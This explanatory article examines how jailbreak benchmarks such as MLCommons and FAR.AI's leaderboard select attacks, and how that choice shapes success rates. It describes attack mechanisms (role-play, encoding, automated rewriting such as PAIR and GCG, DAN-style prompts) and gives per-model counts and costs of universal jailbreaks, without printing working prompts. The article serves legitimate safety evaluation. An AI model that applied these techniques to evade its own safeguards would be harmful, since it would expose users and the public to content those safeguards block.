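# Choosing jailbreak attacks for a benchmark by prevalence, released code and peer review

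## What a jailbreak benchmark measures and why the choice of attacks matters

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model produce content that its safeguards would normally block. For instance, developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with a crime, and a jailbreak disguises or reframes such a request so that the model answers anyway. A jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how often jailbreaks work. Testers apply a fixed set of known attacks to a fixed set of harmful requests, send the resulting prompts to one or more models and count the harmful answers. Developers can use the scores to compare models or decide whether a model is ready for release, and regulators and auditors can use them as evidence.

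Far more attacks exist than any benchmark can run. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, report more than 200 catalogued jailbreak attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which covers attacks on language models in general, draws 6,366 attack records from 932 papers and catalogues 507 attack types. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for its computing-speed benchmarks, published its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 in October 2026. That benchmark used twelve attacks, so its score is based on a small selection of those known.

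### One test from start to finish

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a single test. The test starts with a seed prompt, a harmful request with no trick in it. MLCommons chose 264 of these, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. Suppose a seed prompt asks for advice on shoplifting. The tester sends it to the model unchanged and keeps the reply as a baseline.

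The tester then applies an attack to the same seed prompt. A role-play attack, for example, would place the shoplifting request inside a fictional scene. The resulting text is the attack prompt, which the tester sends to the same model, under the same settings, in a fresh conversation. The imagined attacker can send only one message and read one reply, and has no access to the model's internals.

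Both replies go to the judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. The v1.0 judge is a group of language models that work in stages. They check for a refusal, decode the reply if it is in a cipher or an odd format, and then give it two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures how far the reply presents the act as acceptable, and enablement measures how much practical help it gives. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response harmful. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. A reply that condemns shoplifting but explains how to do it well is therefore harmful, while a story about a thief that contains no usable technique isn't necessarily.

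The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts whose responses the judge counts as harmful:

attack success rate = harmful responses to attack prompts ÷ all judged responses to attack prompts

If 40 of 264 attack prompts draw a harmful response, the success rate is 15.2%. This rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. Some studies count any reply without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt at an answer, and others require a reply that fulfils the harmful request. These differences are one reason the MLCommons team could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Another is that some of the attacks are several years old and were first tested on weaker models.

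### Mechanism, instance, configuration and prompt

The word "attack" can refer to four different things, and a benchmark's results are hard to read unless they stay apart.

An attack mechanism is the general way an attack gets past safeguards, such as role-play or encoding. An attack instance is a specific, reusable attack that represents a mechanism in a benchmark, such as a particular role-play template. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, the methodology paper that preceded v1.0, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) require an instance to be reusable because a prompt crafted once by hand is too narrow to classify. A configuration is the settings used to run an instance, such as the number of rewriting rounds. An attack prompt is the finished text for one seed prompt, so running one instance in one configuration on 264 seed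 prompts yields 264 attack prompts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the same process a compact notation. An attack is a function τ that turns a seed prompt P into a new prompt τ(P). The model L produces a response L(τ(P)). The judge J looks at that response with the original seed in view and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Over n seed prompts the success rate is the average of those ones and zeros:

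attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Every symbol in the formula is somebody's choice. Change τ, the seeds, the model or the judge, and the number can change.

An attack's configuration alone can change its success rate a lot. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt over several rounds based on the target's replies. They combined three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds and tried each of the nine configurations on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, the success rate ranged from 17% to 69%, with a mean of 39.7%. Another attack, which teaches the target a cipher and then sends the request in it, reached 81% in its best configuration but averaged 15.9% over all 36. A paper that reported only the best figure would overstate how well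 the attack works across configurations.

For v1.0, MLCommons tried each attack in a range of documented configurations on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. Its results therefore reflect attacks near their strongest known settings, as far as about 15 prompts can identify those settings. A benchmark that ran the same attacks with default settings could well record lower success rates for the same models.

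### How the mix of attacks moves the score

MLCommons sorts its attacks by mechanism, using its own taxonomy, and reports the share of harmful responses for each category, averaged across the eight models it tested. Role-play and templates had the highest share, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas, which put the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Four other categories fell between 12.0% and 14.9%: encoding and Unicode tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and two kinds of small change to the wording. The strongest category drew harmful responses about two and a half to three times as often as these four.

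An overall score averages across such differences, so it depends on how many attacks of each kind are in the set. Take a benchmark of ten attacks with equal weight, and let each attack perform at its category's average. With eight role-play attacks at 35.7% and two attacks at 12.0%, the overall rate is

(8 × 35.7 + 2 × 12.0) ÷ 10 = 31.0%

With the proportions reversed, it is

(2 × 35.7 + 8 × 12.0) ÷ 10 = 16.7%

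Both calculations use the same models with the same weaknesses, but the second benchmark makes them look nearly twice as safe. Replacing one role-play attack with one weak attack lowers the score by about 2.4 points. The example uses the bottom of the range for the weaker attacks. At the top of that range, 14.9%, the two mixes score 31.5% and 19.1%, which is still a wide gap given that only the choice of attacks differs.

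MLCommons had met the problem a year earlier, in the paper for v0.5, the draft release of the benchmark. In that paper, *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave every attack tactic equal weight. They found that the two strongest tactics had a large effect on the overall score, while the weakest had almost none. Including weak tactics diluted the effect of the strong ones. They concluded that results would "depend critically on the choice of tactics".

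Category rates also vary from one set of models to the next. In v0.5, all but one of the tactics cut at least one model's rate of safe responses by more than 30 points, so a tactic that is weak on average may be very effective against a particular model. The v1.0 figure for encoding attacks may be low because some models could not decode the disguised requests and gave harmless replies for that reason, which is unrelated to safety. A more capable model may decode the same request and comply. A benchmark that dropped encoding attacks because of their 2026 average could miss that change.

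The judge also affects which attacks count toward the score. MLCommons ran twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because the judge could not reliably assess responses to the twelfth. That was the only attack in the content framing and deception category, so the published results have no figure for that category.

### The resilience gap

A raw success rate has a further weakness: some models answer some seed prompts harmfully with no attack at all, and the attack then gets credit for a failure that it did not cause. MLCommons corrects for this with the resilience gap, which Goel and colleagues introduced in v0.5:

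resilience gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

In MLCommons's example, a model that responds safely 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. In v1.0, the share of harmful responses rose from 11.08% on the plain seed prompts to 18.65% on the attack prompts, a gap of 7.57 points.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Under attack, the two hazards had similar success rates, with harmful responses to 16.67% of requests about violent crimes and 17.67% of requests for sexual content. Without an attack, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. Attacks therefore defeated a safeguard that had been almost fully effective for violent crimes, but made harmful responses slightly less common for sexual content, with a gap of −2.64 points. The baseline samples are small, though. With 24 seeds and eight models, each hazard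 has 192 baseline responses, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents only three harmful responses.

Three of the eight models had negative gaps overall. Maple and colleagues suggest in the v1.0 paper that the models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, the judge may have failed to understand disguised answers, or the models may have recognised the jailbreak itself and refused for that reason. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations. Only the last would be a real defence, and it may work only against familiar attacks.

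### Why the fall from 19.8 to 7.57 does not show safer models

The average resilience gap was 19.8 points in v0.5 and 7.57 in v1.0. The two releases differ in nearly everything that goes into the number, so the drop doesn't show that safety improved over the year.

| | v0.5 (October 2025) | v1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39 | 8 |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 across 12 hazards | 264 across 11 hazards |
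| Attacks behind the score | at least 19, using templates or encoding | 11, across seven categories |
| Judge | one language model with a tailored prompt | several language models in stages |
| Harmful responses the judge missed in validation | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses the judge wrongly flagged in validation | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Safe-response rate without attack | 79.89% | 88.92% |
| Safe-response rate under attack | 60.07% | 81.35% |
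| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

The choice of models could explain much of the difference. The three v1.0 models with no more than 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 figure. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. A panel with more small models would have produced a higher average.

The change of seeds probably had the opposite effect, widening the gap. For v1.0, MLCommons tried its candidate prompts on twelve models, kept those that drew a harmful response from at least two, and favoured those that most of the models handled safely. This lowers the share of harmful responses at baseline, which leaves attacks more room to raise it.

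The judges' error rates are too high and too unstable to correct for. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses should flag at least that share of any set of responses, yet the v1.0 judge flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack. The error rates from the validation sample evidently did not carry over to the main run, where nobody has measured them.

A different selection of attacks could also produce a difference as large as the one between the releases, without any change in the models. With the v1.0 baseline of 11.08% harmful responses, the invented mix above that is heavy in role-play gives a resilience gap of 19.9 points, and the one light in role-play gives 5.7. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because MLCommons concealed which tactics it used in v0.5 and has not published the list of attacks for v1.0. MLCommons had warned in its methodology paper that apparent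 gains in robustness might come from a changed attack set, and in the v1.0 paper it tells readers not to take the lower gap as direct evidence of improved safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Larger samples would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers are estimates of different things. They argue that success rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. A fair test of progress between 2025 and 2026 would use the same attacks, seeds and judge, and change only the models.

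Holding the attacks fixed makes a benchmark's scores comparable, but the selection of attacks can still be lopsided. For each attack they include, the benchmark's builders need a reason that an outsider can check. Three kinds of evidence can help to supply one: the attack appears repeatedly in studies by independent teams (prevalence), its creators have published the templates, code or other material that lets others rerun it (released artifacts), and its paper has passed expert review at a conference or journal (peer review).

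## What a chosen attack is meant to represent

MLCommons describes the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark as representative. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI that compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks, describes its attacks the same way. The two groups sampled quite different things, but they can both be right because their samples can represent different populations. A survey of 1,000 people might represent a country's adults, its voters or its hospital patients, but each would require choosing the 1,000 differently. In a jailbreak benchmark, the target population is the whole set of attacks that the sample is meant to represent.

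According to Chouldechova and colleagues, what an attack success rate estimates depends on a threat model with three parts: what counts as a harmful response, which harmful requests attackers are likely to make, and the conditions they work under, including their knowledge, resources and method of attack. If a study doesn't state its threat model, a result such as "40% of the prompts worked" applies only to the prompts tested.

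Suppose, to take an invented case, that only three attacks existed, each with its own mechanism.

| Attack | Success rate against the model | Share of published studies | Share of real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Encoding | 10% | 60% | 9% |
| Automated rewriting | 60% | 10% | 1% |

A benchmark that represents published studies weights each success rate by the attack's share of those studies:

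0.3 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 21%

Three attack success rates are correct for the same model: 28.5% with weights taken from real attempts, 33.3% with equal weights for the three mechanisms, and 60% for an attacker who knows which attack works best.

### Four target populations

The published literature is the easiest population of attacks to sample because researchers can search it. A good sample starts from a documented search and includes attacks in proportion to their prevalence across studies. Requiring peer review narrows the population to attacks in accepted papers. Released code makes an attack easier to run, but a benchmark that includes only attacks with public code represents only that part of the literature.

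Even published attacks are hard to list completely. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* collected 932 papers from a public database of security research and checked them against the references of an independent survey. The survey cited 26 attack papers within the database's scope. Only eight were in the collection, although other papers in it described the techniques from all 18 missing ones. The literature also changes quickly. The collection has three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026, so a sample drawn in proportion to the number of papers would mostly reflect recent research interests.

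Attacks that people use form a second population. A good sample would come from user logs or incident records, with each attack weighted by the number of attempts. Prevalence matters here too, but only when measured among users, since a count of papers reflects what researchers find interesting. Released templates are indirectly relevant because people can copy them. Peer review is barely relevant, as someone who copies a prompt from a forum is unlikely to check whether a conference accepted it. MLCommons came close to this population in v0.5, which applied "public (widely shared and known)" attacks. However, wide sharing is weak evidence of use, because people may share an attack as a curiosity and rarely try it on anything harmful.

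A third option is to represent the range of mechanisms. A good sample then has at least one attack for every mechanism in a stated classification, and the benchmark weights the mechanisms equally or reports them separately, so popularity doesn't decide how much each one counts. The builders then use the three criteria to choose which attack represents each mechanism. Repeated use suggests that an attack is typical of its kind, released code helps testers run it as its creators did, and peer review offers some assurance that it worked as described.

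Finally, a developer may want to know about the strongest attack that a determined adversary could mount. An average over a sample of attacks gives little information about this maximum. The appropriate test is a search, in which skilled people or automated systems get access to the model, a budget and enough time to look for its worst failure. None of the three criteria identifies the strongest attack, and prevalence can even mislead, because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate most widely. A fixed set of attacks cannot set an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve, because that attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the model. Fixed attacks tend to plateau, as Timm and colleagues observe, and adaptive methods can still succeed where they do.

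### Sampling by mechanism in the MLCommons taxonomy

MLCommons chose to represent the range of mechanisms. In the methodology paper of February 2026, Maple and colleagues set out a taxonomy, or classification, of attacks that fit into a single message. It groups attacks by mechanism, whatever harm the attacker is after. At the top are four families:

- Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
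- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code, unusual characters or a structured format.
- Overt carriers use plain language, such as a role-play scene or an instruction to ignore the rules.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of the message fit together.

The families divide into eight categories, which divide into seventeen leaves, the most specific classes. The perturbation family, for example, has two categories and four leaves. One category covers edits that someone makes by hand for one prompt, changing either characters or phrases. The other covers edits designed to work on many prompts, which are either short strings found by automated search or rewordings that carry over from one model to another.

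To build the tree, the team searched scholarly databases and curated online lists for attacks from 2015 to 2025. They drafted the branches, tried to place each known attack on a leaf, and redrew the branches whenever an attack fitted two leaves or none. They stopped when every attack in the collection had exactly one leaf and every leaf had at least one documented attack. Without the one-leaf rule, an attack could count twice in the coverage figures, and two organisations could label the same set of attacks differently.

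The main argument for sampling this way is that informal collections become unbalanced. Maple and colleagues argue in the methodology paper that these collections fill up with well-publicised styles, especially role-play, and give little space to less visible mechanisms such as encoding. A developer can then improve a model's score by defending against the familiar styles alone. Nobody can correct the imbalance by testing every prompt, because each mechanism allows a practically endless number of them. Results by mechanism also help developers repair a model, because failures on encoded requests need a different fix from failures on role-play. In its summary of the project's lessons, MLCommons (2026) concluded that selection should start from documented mechanisms instead of ad hoc collections.

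*MultiBreak* (2026), a large benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, shows this imbalance. It has 5,796 entries for gradual escalation, 3,707 for role and scene manipulation and 34 for obfuscation and encoding. Its focus on conversations explains some of the difference. Still, the 34 entries make up less than 0.4% of the total, so a model could fail all of them with almost no effect on its overall score.

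Sampling by mechanism with equal weights makes a rare mechanism count as much as a common one, so the average is a poor measure of the risk from ordinary misuse. Covering every category can also leave gaps within them. In the v1.0 paper, Maple and colleagues report at least one attack in each of the eight categories but not on every leaf. The benchmark used twelve attacks with one leaf each, so at least five of the seventeen leaves had no attack.

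If a leaf has only one attack, the result represents the whole leaf only if the other attacks on it behave similarly. There is reason to doubt this, because the success rate of even one attack, PAIR, varied considerably with its configuration. MLCommons limits how many attacks it must run by sorting them into tiers and reporting scores on the first, but with a small first tier, the scores depend more on the assumption that similar attacks give similar results.

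Researchers also disagree about what the mechanisms are, so any claim to cover all of them depends on the classification used. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, including persuasion and data poisoning, which MLCommons excludes when it happens during training. *SoK* (2026) re-sorts the MLCommons classes in PIAtlas, its map of prompt-injection techniques, and finds that they mix how an attack prompt is built with how an attacker searches for one that works. PIAtlas leaves out the search methods. The objection has some force, because two different searches can end in the same kind of prompt, and a defence that blocks the prompt would stop both.

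### How much of the field existing benchmarks cover

Researchers can also use a classification to audit other people's benchmarks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* does this with the 507 attack types that form the leaves of its taxonomy. Of these, 401 contain at least one attack that a language model extracted from the papers. The other 106 are placeholders for attacks that the team knew from other security literature or judged possible.

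The team then placed each leaf in a grid of four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets: harmful output, control of the system and its tools, private information, and disruption of the service. The columns are the defences that the attack gets past. For instance, an attack in the persuasion column works on a model whose safety training fails against social manipulation, and one in the planted-text column works on a model that follows instructions hidden in a web page or document.

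The audit focused mainly on three benchmarks. HarmBench tests 18 attack methods, all aimed at harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test tool-using AI agents against planted text. In the grid below, each number is a count of leaves. H marks a cell that HarmBench covers at least partly, and A marks a cell that both agent benchmarks cover.

| Attacker's target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio and video | Planted text | Model internals |
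|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of system and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (A) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (A) | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together the benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Excluding the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly leaves four. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells. Among the three core benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares none with either, although the paper describes all three as having no cells in common.

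The 25% figure is alarming if the target population is every attack on a language model, but much less so if it is jailbreaks, which belong almost entirely in the top row. HarmBench covers four of the six cells in that row, which is 67% of the row and 17% of the whole grid. Those four cells contain 364 of the row's 377 leaves, or 97%, but HarmBench's 18 methods can match at most 18 leaves, about 5% of the row. Because its coverage ranges from 5% to 97% depending on the unit and the population, a coverage percentage is hard to interpret unless its denominator is clear.

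The grid's counts are also less exact than they look. Two people who classified the same 115 attacks agreed on the cell 86.1% of the time. A second language model agreed with the first on the row for 94.5% of 200 attacks, but on the cell for only 80.5%. The counts also depend on how well the team merged different names for the same attack. In one cell, the taxonomy has no leaf for stealing private information through planted text, even though two benchmarks test this, so an empty cell in a literature-based taxonomy is poor evidence that the attack does not exist.

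The largest gaps are still too wide for such errors to explain. None of the six benchmarks tests any attack in the bottom row or the last column. Published attacks on availability can make a model generate up to 46 times as many tokens, the units of text that operators pay for. A jailbreak benchmark may reasonably leave these attacks out, as long as nobody reads its score as a measure of security in general.

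### Attacks that combine mechanisms

An attacker can put an encoded request inside a role-play scene, and the attack may need both parts to work. Such attacks are hard to place in any scheme that gives each attack one class. MLCommons assigns them by their dominant mechanism. Where no mechanism clearly dominates, the methodology paper defers the attack to a later version.

The rule keeps labels consistent, but it may exclude some of the most dangerous attacks. Timm and colleagues note that jailbreaks often become more effective when attackers combine techniques. The dominant label can also mislead. If a model resists plain role-play but fails when the request is also encoded, reporting the failure under role-play directs the developer to the wrong defence.

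Some classifications add a class for combinations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a category of mixed attacks, which draw on at least two of its three main groups, and *JailBound* (2026) has one for compositional or hybrid attacks. This gives every attack a class, but the attacks in a mixed class may have little in common, so one of them cannot represent the rest. Giving each combination its own class is impractical, because the seventeen MLCommons leaves allow 136 pairs and 680 triples, even without counting differences in the order of the parts or their settings.

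### FAR.AI's sample of accessible techniques

FAR.AI avoided the problem by sampling combinations of techniques. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, no known or easily discovered attack built from a set of accessible techniques should reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. The target population is therefore the attacks someone could assemble from those techniques. It overlaps with the attacks people use, but FAR.AI did not measure how often anyone uses them.

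*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes a set of 67 techniques that the team took mainly from papers, code repositories and online communities. According to the announcement, a person could find the parts behind some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of web searching. The team usually adapted a technique instead of copying a public prompt, because it expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts. Public availability therefore mattered a great deal in the selection, and peer review was not required.

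Of the 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 support or disguise it. Even with limits on which techniques can be combined, more than 100 million attacks are possible. The team drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core techniques. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, designed another 500 with the same even spread, choosing supporting techniques that tend to work in practice.

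Each attack then went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72. An attack that passed all three rounds in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that an attacker can reuse for most requests in that domain.

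| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The two samples use the same techniques but give very different results. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-built ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The random sample describes the typical combination of techniques, while the expert sample is closer to what a skilled attacker would try. Random sampling understated how badly the models could fail, but it was a good guide to which domains were weakest. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the success rates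 of the two samples had a rank correlation of 0.93.

Combining techniques at random is also a way to avoid the one-leaf rule, because no one has to decide which part of an attack is dominant. Since the techniques varied independently, the team could estimate what each one adds by comparing the success rates of attacks with and without it. This estimate is an average over many combinations, so it can miss a technique that works only with one particular other technique.

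The costs in the table are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one succeeds × attempts per candidate

The imagined attacker tries each candidate attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and confirms the survivors on about 100. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, since ten small variations on one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated attacks would. An attacker searching at random is less likely to come across that one idea than any of ten unrelated ones.

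By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where no attack in either sample reached the 75% bar. Without the quick first test, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between about $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices, especially as they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The jailbreak counts are probably too low, since the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

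The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not rule out working attacks, and FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". When 1,000 random draws produce no success, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 0.3%. But there are 100 million combinations, so as many as about 300,000 could work and random search would still seldom find one. The expert's 500 failures make easy successes less likely, though they reflect one person's judgement about what to combine. The team also left out every method that adapts to the target, mainly because of the expense.

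## Repeated appearance in independent studies

Maple and colleagues limited the MLCommons taxonomy to mechanisms "repeatedly observed" in security research and red-teaming. When a new attack fits no branch of the tree, their procedure is to look for other attacks that use the same trick before giving it a branch of its own. Both rules rely on prevalence, which is how often an attack appears in a stated body of evidence:

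prevalence = items that contain the attack ÷ all items in the body of evidence

An item may be a paper, a prompt posted online or a conversation with a chatbot. An attack can be common in one kind of item and almost absent from another.

### Four things a count can measure

A paper may propose an attack, rerun it as a baseline, or only cite it, and people may also use the attack outside research. Suppose one team proposes an attack, four others rerun it, 60 more papers only cite it, and nobody uses it outside research. The attack's count is 1 if it includes only the proposal, 5 if it also includes reruns, 65 if it also includes citations, and 0 if it includes only use outside research.

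A paper that proposes an attack shows that it worked for its inventors. A second proposal of the same attack from an unconnected team would be strong evidence that it works, but such cases are rare. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* reviewed 76 doubtful claims of novelty in its collection and found only five rediscoveries that did not credit the earlier work. Some of those may be missing citations rather than independent discoveries.

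Reruns are the most useful of the four for judging whether an attack works, because another team has tried it. But a failed rerun raises the count as much as a successful one. A team presenting a new attack also has little reason to tune the old one it is trying to beat, and the results for PAIR showed how much settings matter.

A bare citation shows only that the citing authors had heard of the attack. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* quotes an estimate that 58% of citations in computer science are bare.

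These counts are hard to separate afterwards using the attack records in that audit. About 18% of the records are claims to have introduced a new attack, and the rest carry a single label that covers reruns, extensions and passing references. The most-mentioned attack is GCG, which uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. It appears in 376 of the 863 papers that contained at least one relevant attack, or 44%. AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts automatically, appears in 259, or 30%. These figures are good measures of how well known the attacks are, but a benchmark builder can't use them to determine how many teams got either attack to work.

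### What recurrence is supposed to show

The argument for prevalence is that an attack seen in many studies is real, reusable and not one team's accident.

Showing that an attack is real takes successful reruns, not citations. Showing that it is reusable also takes reruns on varied harmful requests. If every team uses the same requests, the reruns show that the attack is reusable on those requests and perhaps no others. Researchers also tend to rerun whatever is easy to run, so an equally good attack without public code may never be tested again.

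To rule out an accident, the studies must be independent, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error more likely in the other. Suppose each of two studies has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting that an attack works. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 12%. If both studies use the same faulty code, it is close to 20%, and the second study adds almost no evidence.

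Studies that share authors, code or prompt sets are not independent evidence. Authors tend to reuse the same models and judges from one study to the next. Studies that use the same code share its bugs and default settings, and those that use the same prompt set share its mislabelled or unusually easy items.

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. If n results are equally variable and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent results. This multiplier is the design effect. Dividing by it gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

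effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between papers is 0.5, twelve papers count as 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8, independent papers. A hundred count as 1.98, and the total can't exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 2, however many papers there are. If r is 0.1, twelve papers count as 5.7.

These numbers are invented, and r is hard to estimate for real papers. Estimating it would require many attacks that the same teams had all rerun, and differences between their models and judges would be hard to tell apart from shared errors. The correlation also varies from pair to pair. A cruder method is to group the papers that share authors, code or prompts and count each group once. This ignores any independent work within a group, and it misses undisclosed links. The result is still much closer to the number of separate trials than a count of papers is.

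Several studies share material from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak prompts and voted on whether they worked. The site ran from early 2023 to 2024. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses 78 prompts from it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses 79 from the same months, along with prompts from elsewhere. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses archived copies of the site and the data that Shen's team had published. JailbreakBench, one of the benchmarks in the 2026 audit, also includes handwritten prompts from JailbreakChat.

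The site's best-known prompts appear in four research projects, but all four got them from that one website, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the prompts are common. The projects can still provide partly separate evidence that the prompts work, where the teams ran their own tests. Reusing data can also spread errors. Piet and colleagues judged the labels in Shen's data inaccurate and redid them by hand, and a team that reused the data unchanged would have inherited the mistakes.

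### One attack under 29 names

Counting attacks first requires deciding which mentions refer to the same one. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* merged its 6,366 records into 2,521 attack groups, using spelling rules and more than 50 handmade lists of variant names. GCG had 29 names and AutoDAN had 11, so a search for one name would miss some of the papers, and counting each name as a separate attack would split GCG into 29 entries. Merging can also put different methods in the same group, as it had in 16 of the doubtful cases reviewed for the paper.

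It is also unclear how different a variant must be to count as a new attack. The audit's class for GCG contains 67 attack groups, 27 of which include a claim to be new. They could reasonably count as one attack with many refinements or as 67 attacks. Ranking classes by their number of attack groups puts GCG behind small alterations to images, which has 126 groups.

An invented set of 38 papers, each using one attack, shows how far the choice can change a ranking.

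| Name in the papers | Template | Mechanism | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Automated search | 10 |
| B | 2 | Role-play | 7 |
| C | 2 | Role-play | 6 |
| D | 3 | Encoding | 5 |
| E | 4 | Encoding | 5 |
| F | 5 | Encoding | 5 |

A is the most common attack by name, appearing in 10 papers. Template 2 is the most common template, with 13 papers, because it includes both B and C, which are the same text under two names. Encoding is the most common mechanism, with 15 papers, although none of its attacks is among the three most common names.

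Deciding which mechanisms a benchmark should cover requires counting appearances by mechanism, while choosing an attack instance to represent role-play requires counting them by template. Counting by name is easiest but doesn't answer either question.

### Attacks in real use

To study how people shared jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' own tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly, but this doesn't show how often the tags were right.

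To find versions of the same attack, the team measured how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another. It linked pairs that were similar enough and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups were small, typically involving two accounts on two sources and lasting 42 days. The eleven largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

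The naming problem also affects DAN, short for "do anything now", a prompt that tells the model to play a character without restrictions. The name is among the ten most distinctive terms in four of the eleven largest groups, so it refers to at least four attacks with different text.

Shen's counts measure sharing, which is weak evidence of use. One Discord account shared 36 of the jailbreaks, so the number of accounts is a better guide to independent interest than the number of posts. Members of another Discord group asked others not to repost prompts publicly in case developers noticed, and the group's attack took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

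Piet and colleagues came slightly closer to measuring use by taking votes into account. Only the harmless requests in their dataset come from chat logs, although they describe the dataset as real user interactions. For each day from February to December 2023, they drew jailbreak prompts at random, with probability proportional to votes on JailbreakChat, and they added relabelled prompts from Shen's collection. They explain that privacy restrictions rule out testing on model providers' traffic. The providers therefore hold the logs that could settle how often people use each attack. Neither study covers anything after 2023.

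In a red-teaming exercise, researchers can observe attackers directly, though the group is less typical. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They had nine tasks, such as eliciting biased answers or extracting a hidden word. They produced 1,364 dialogues, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled each dialogue with every technique it contained, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

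| Attack family | Dialogues | Share of all dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
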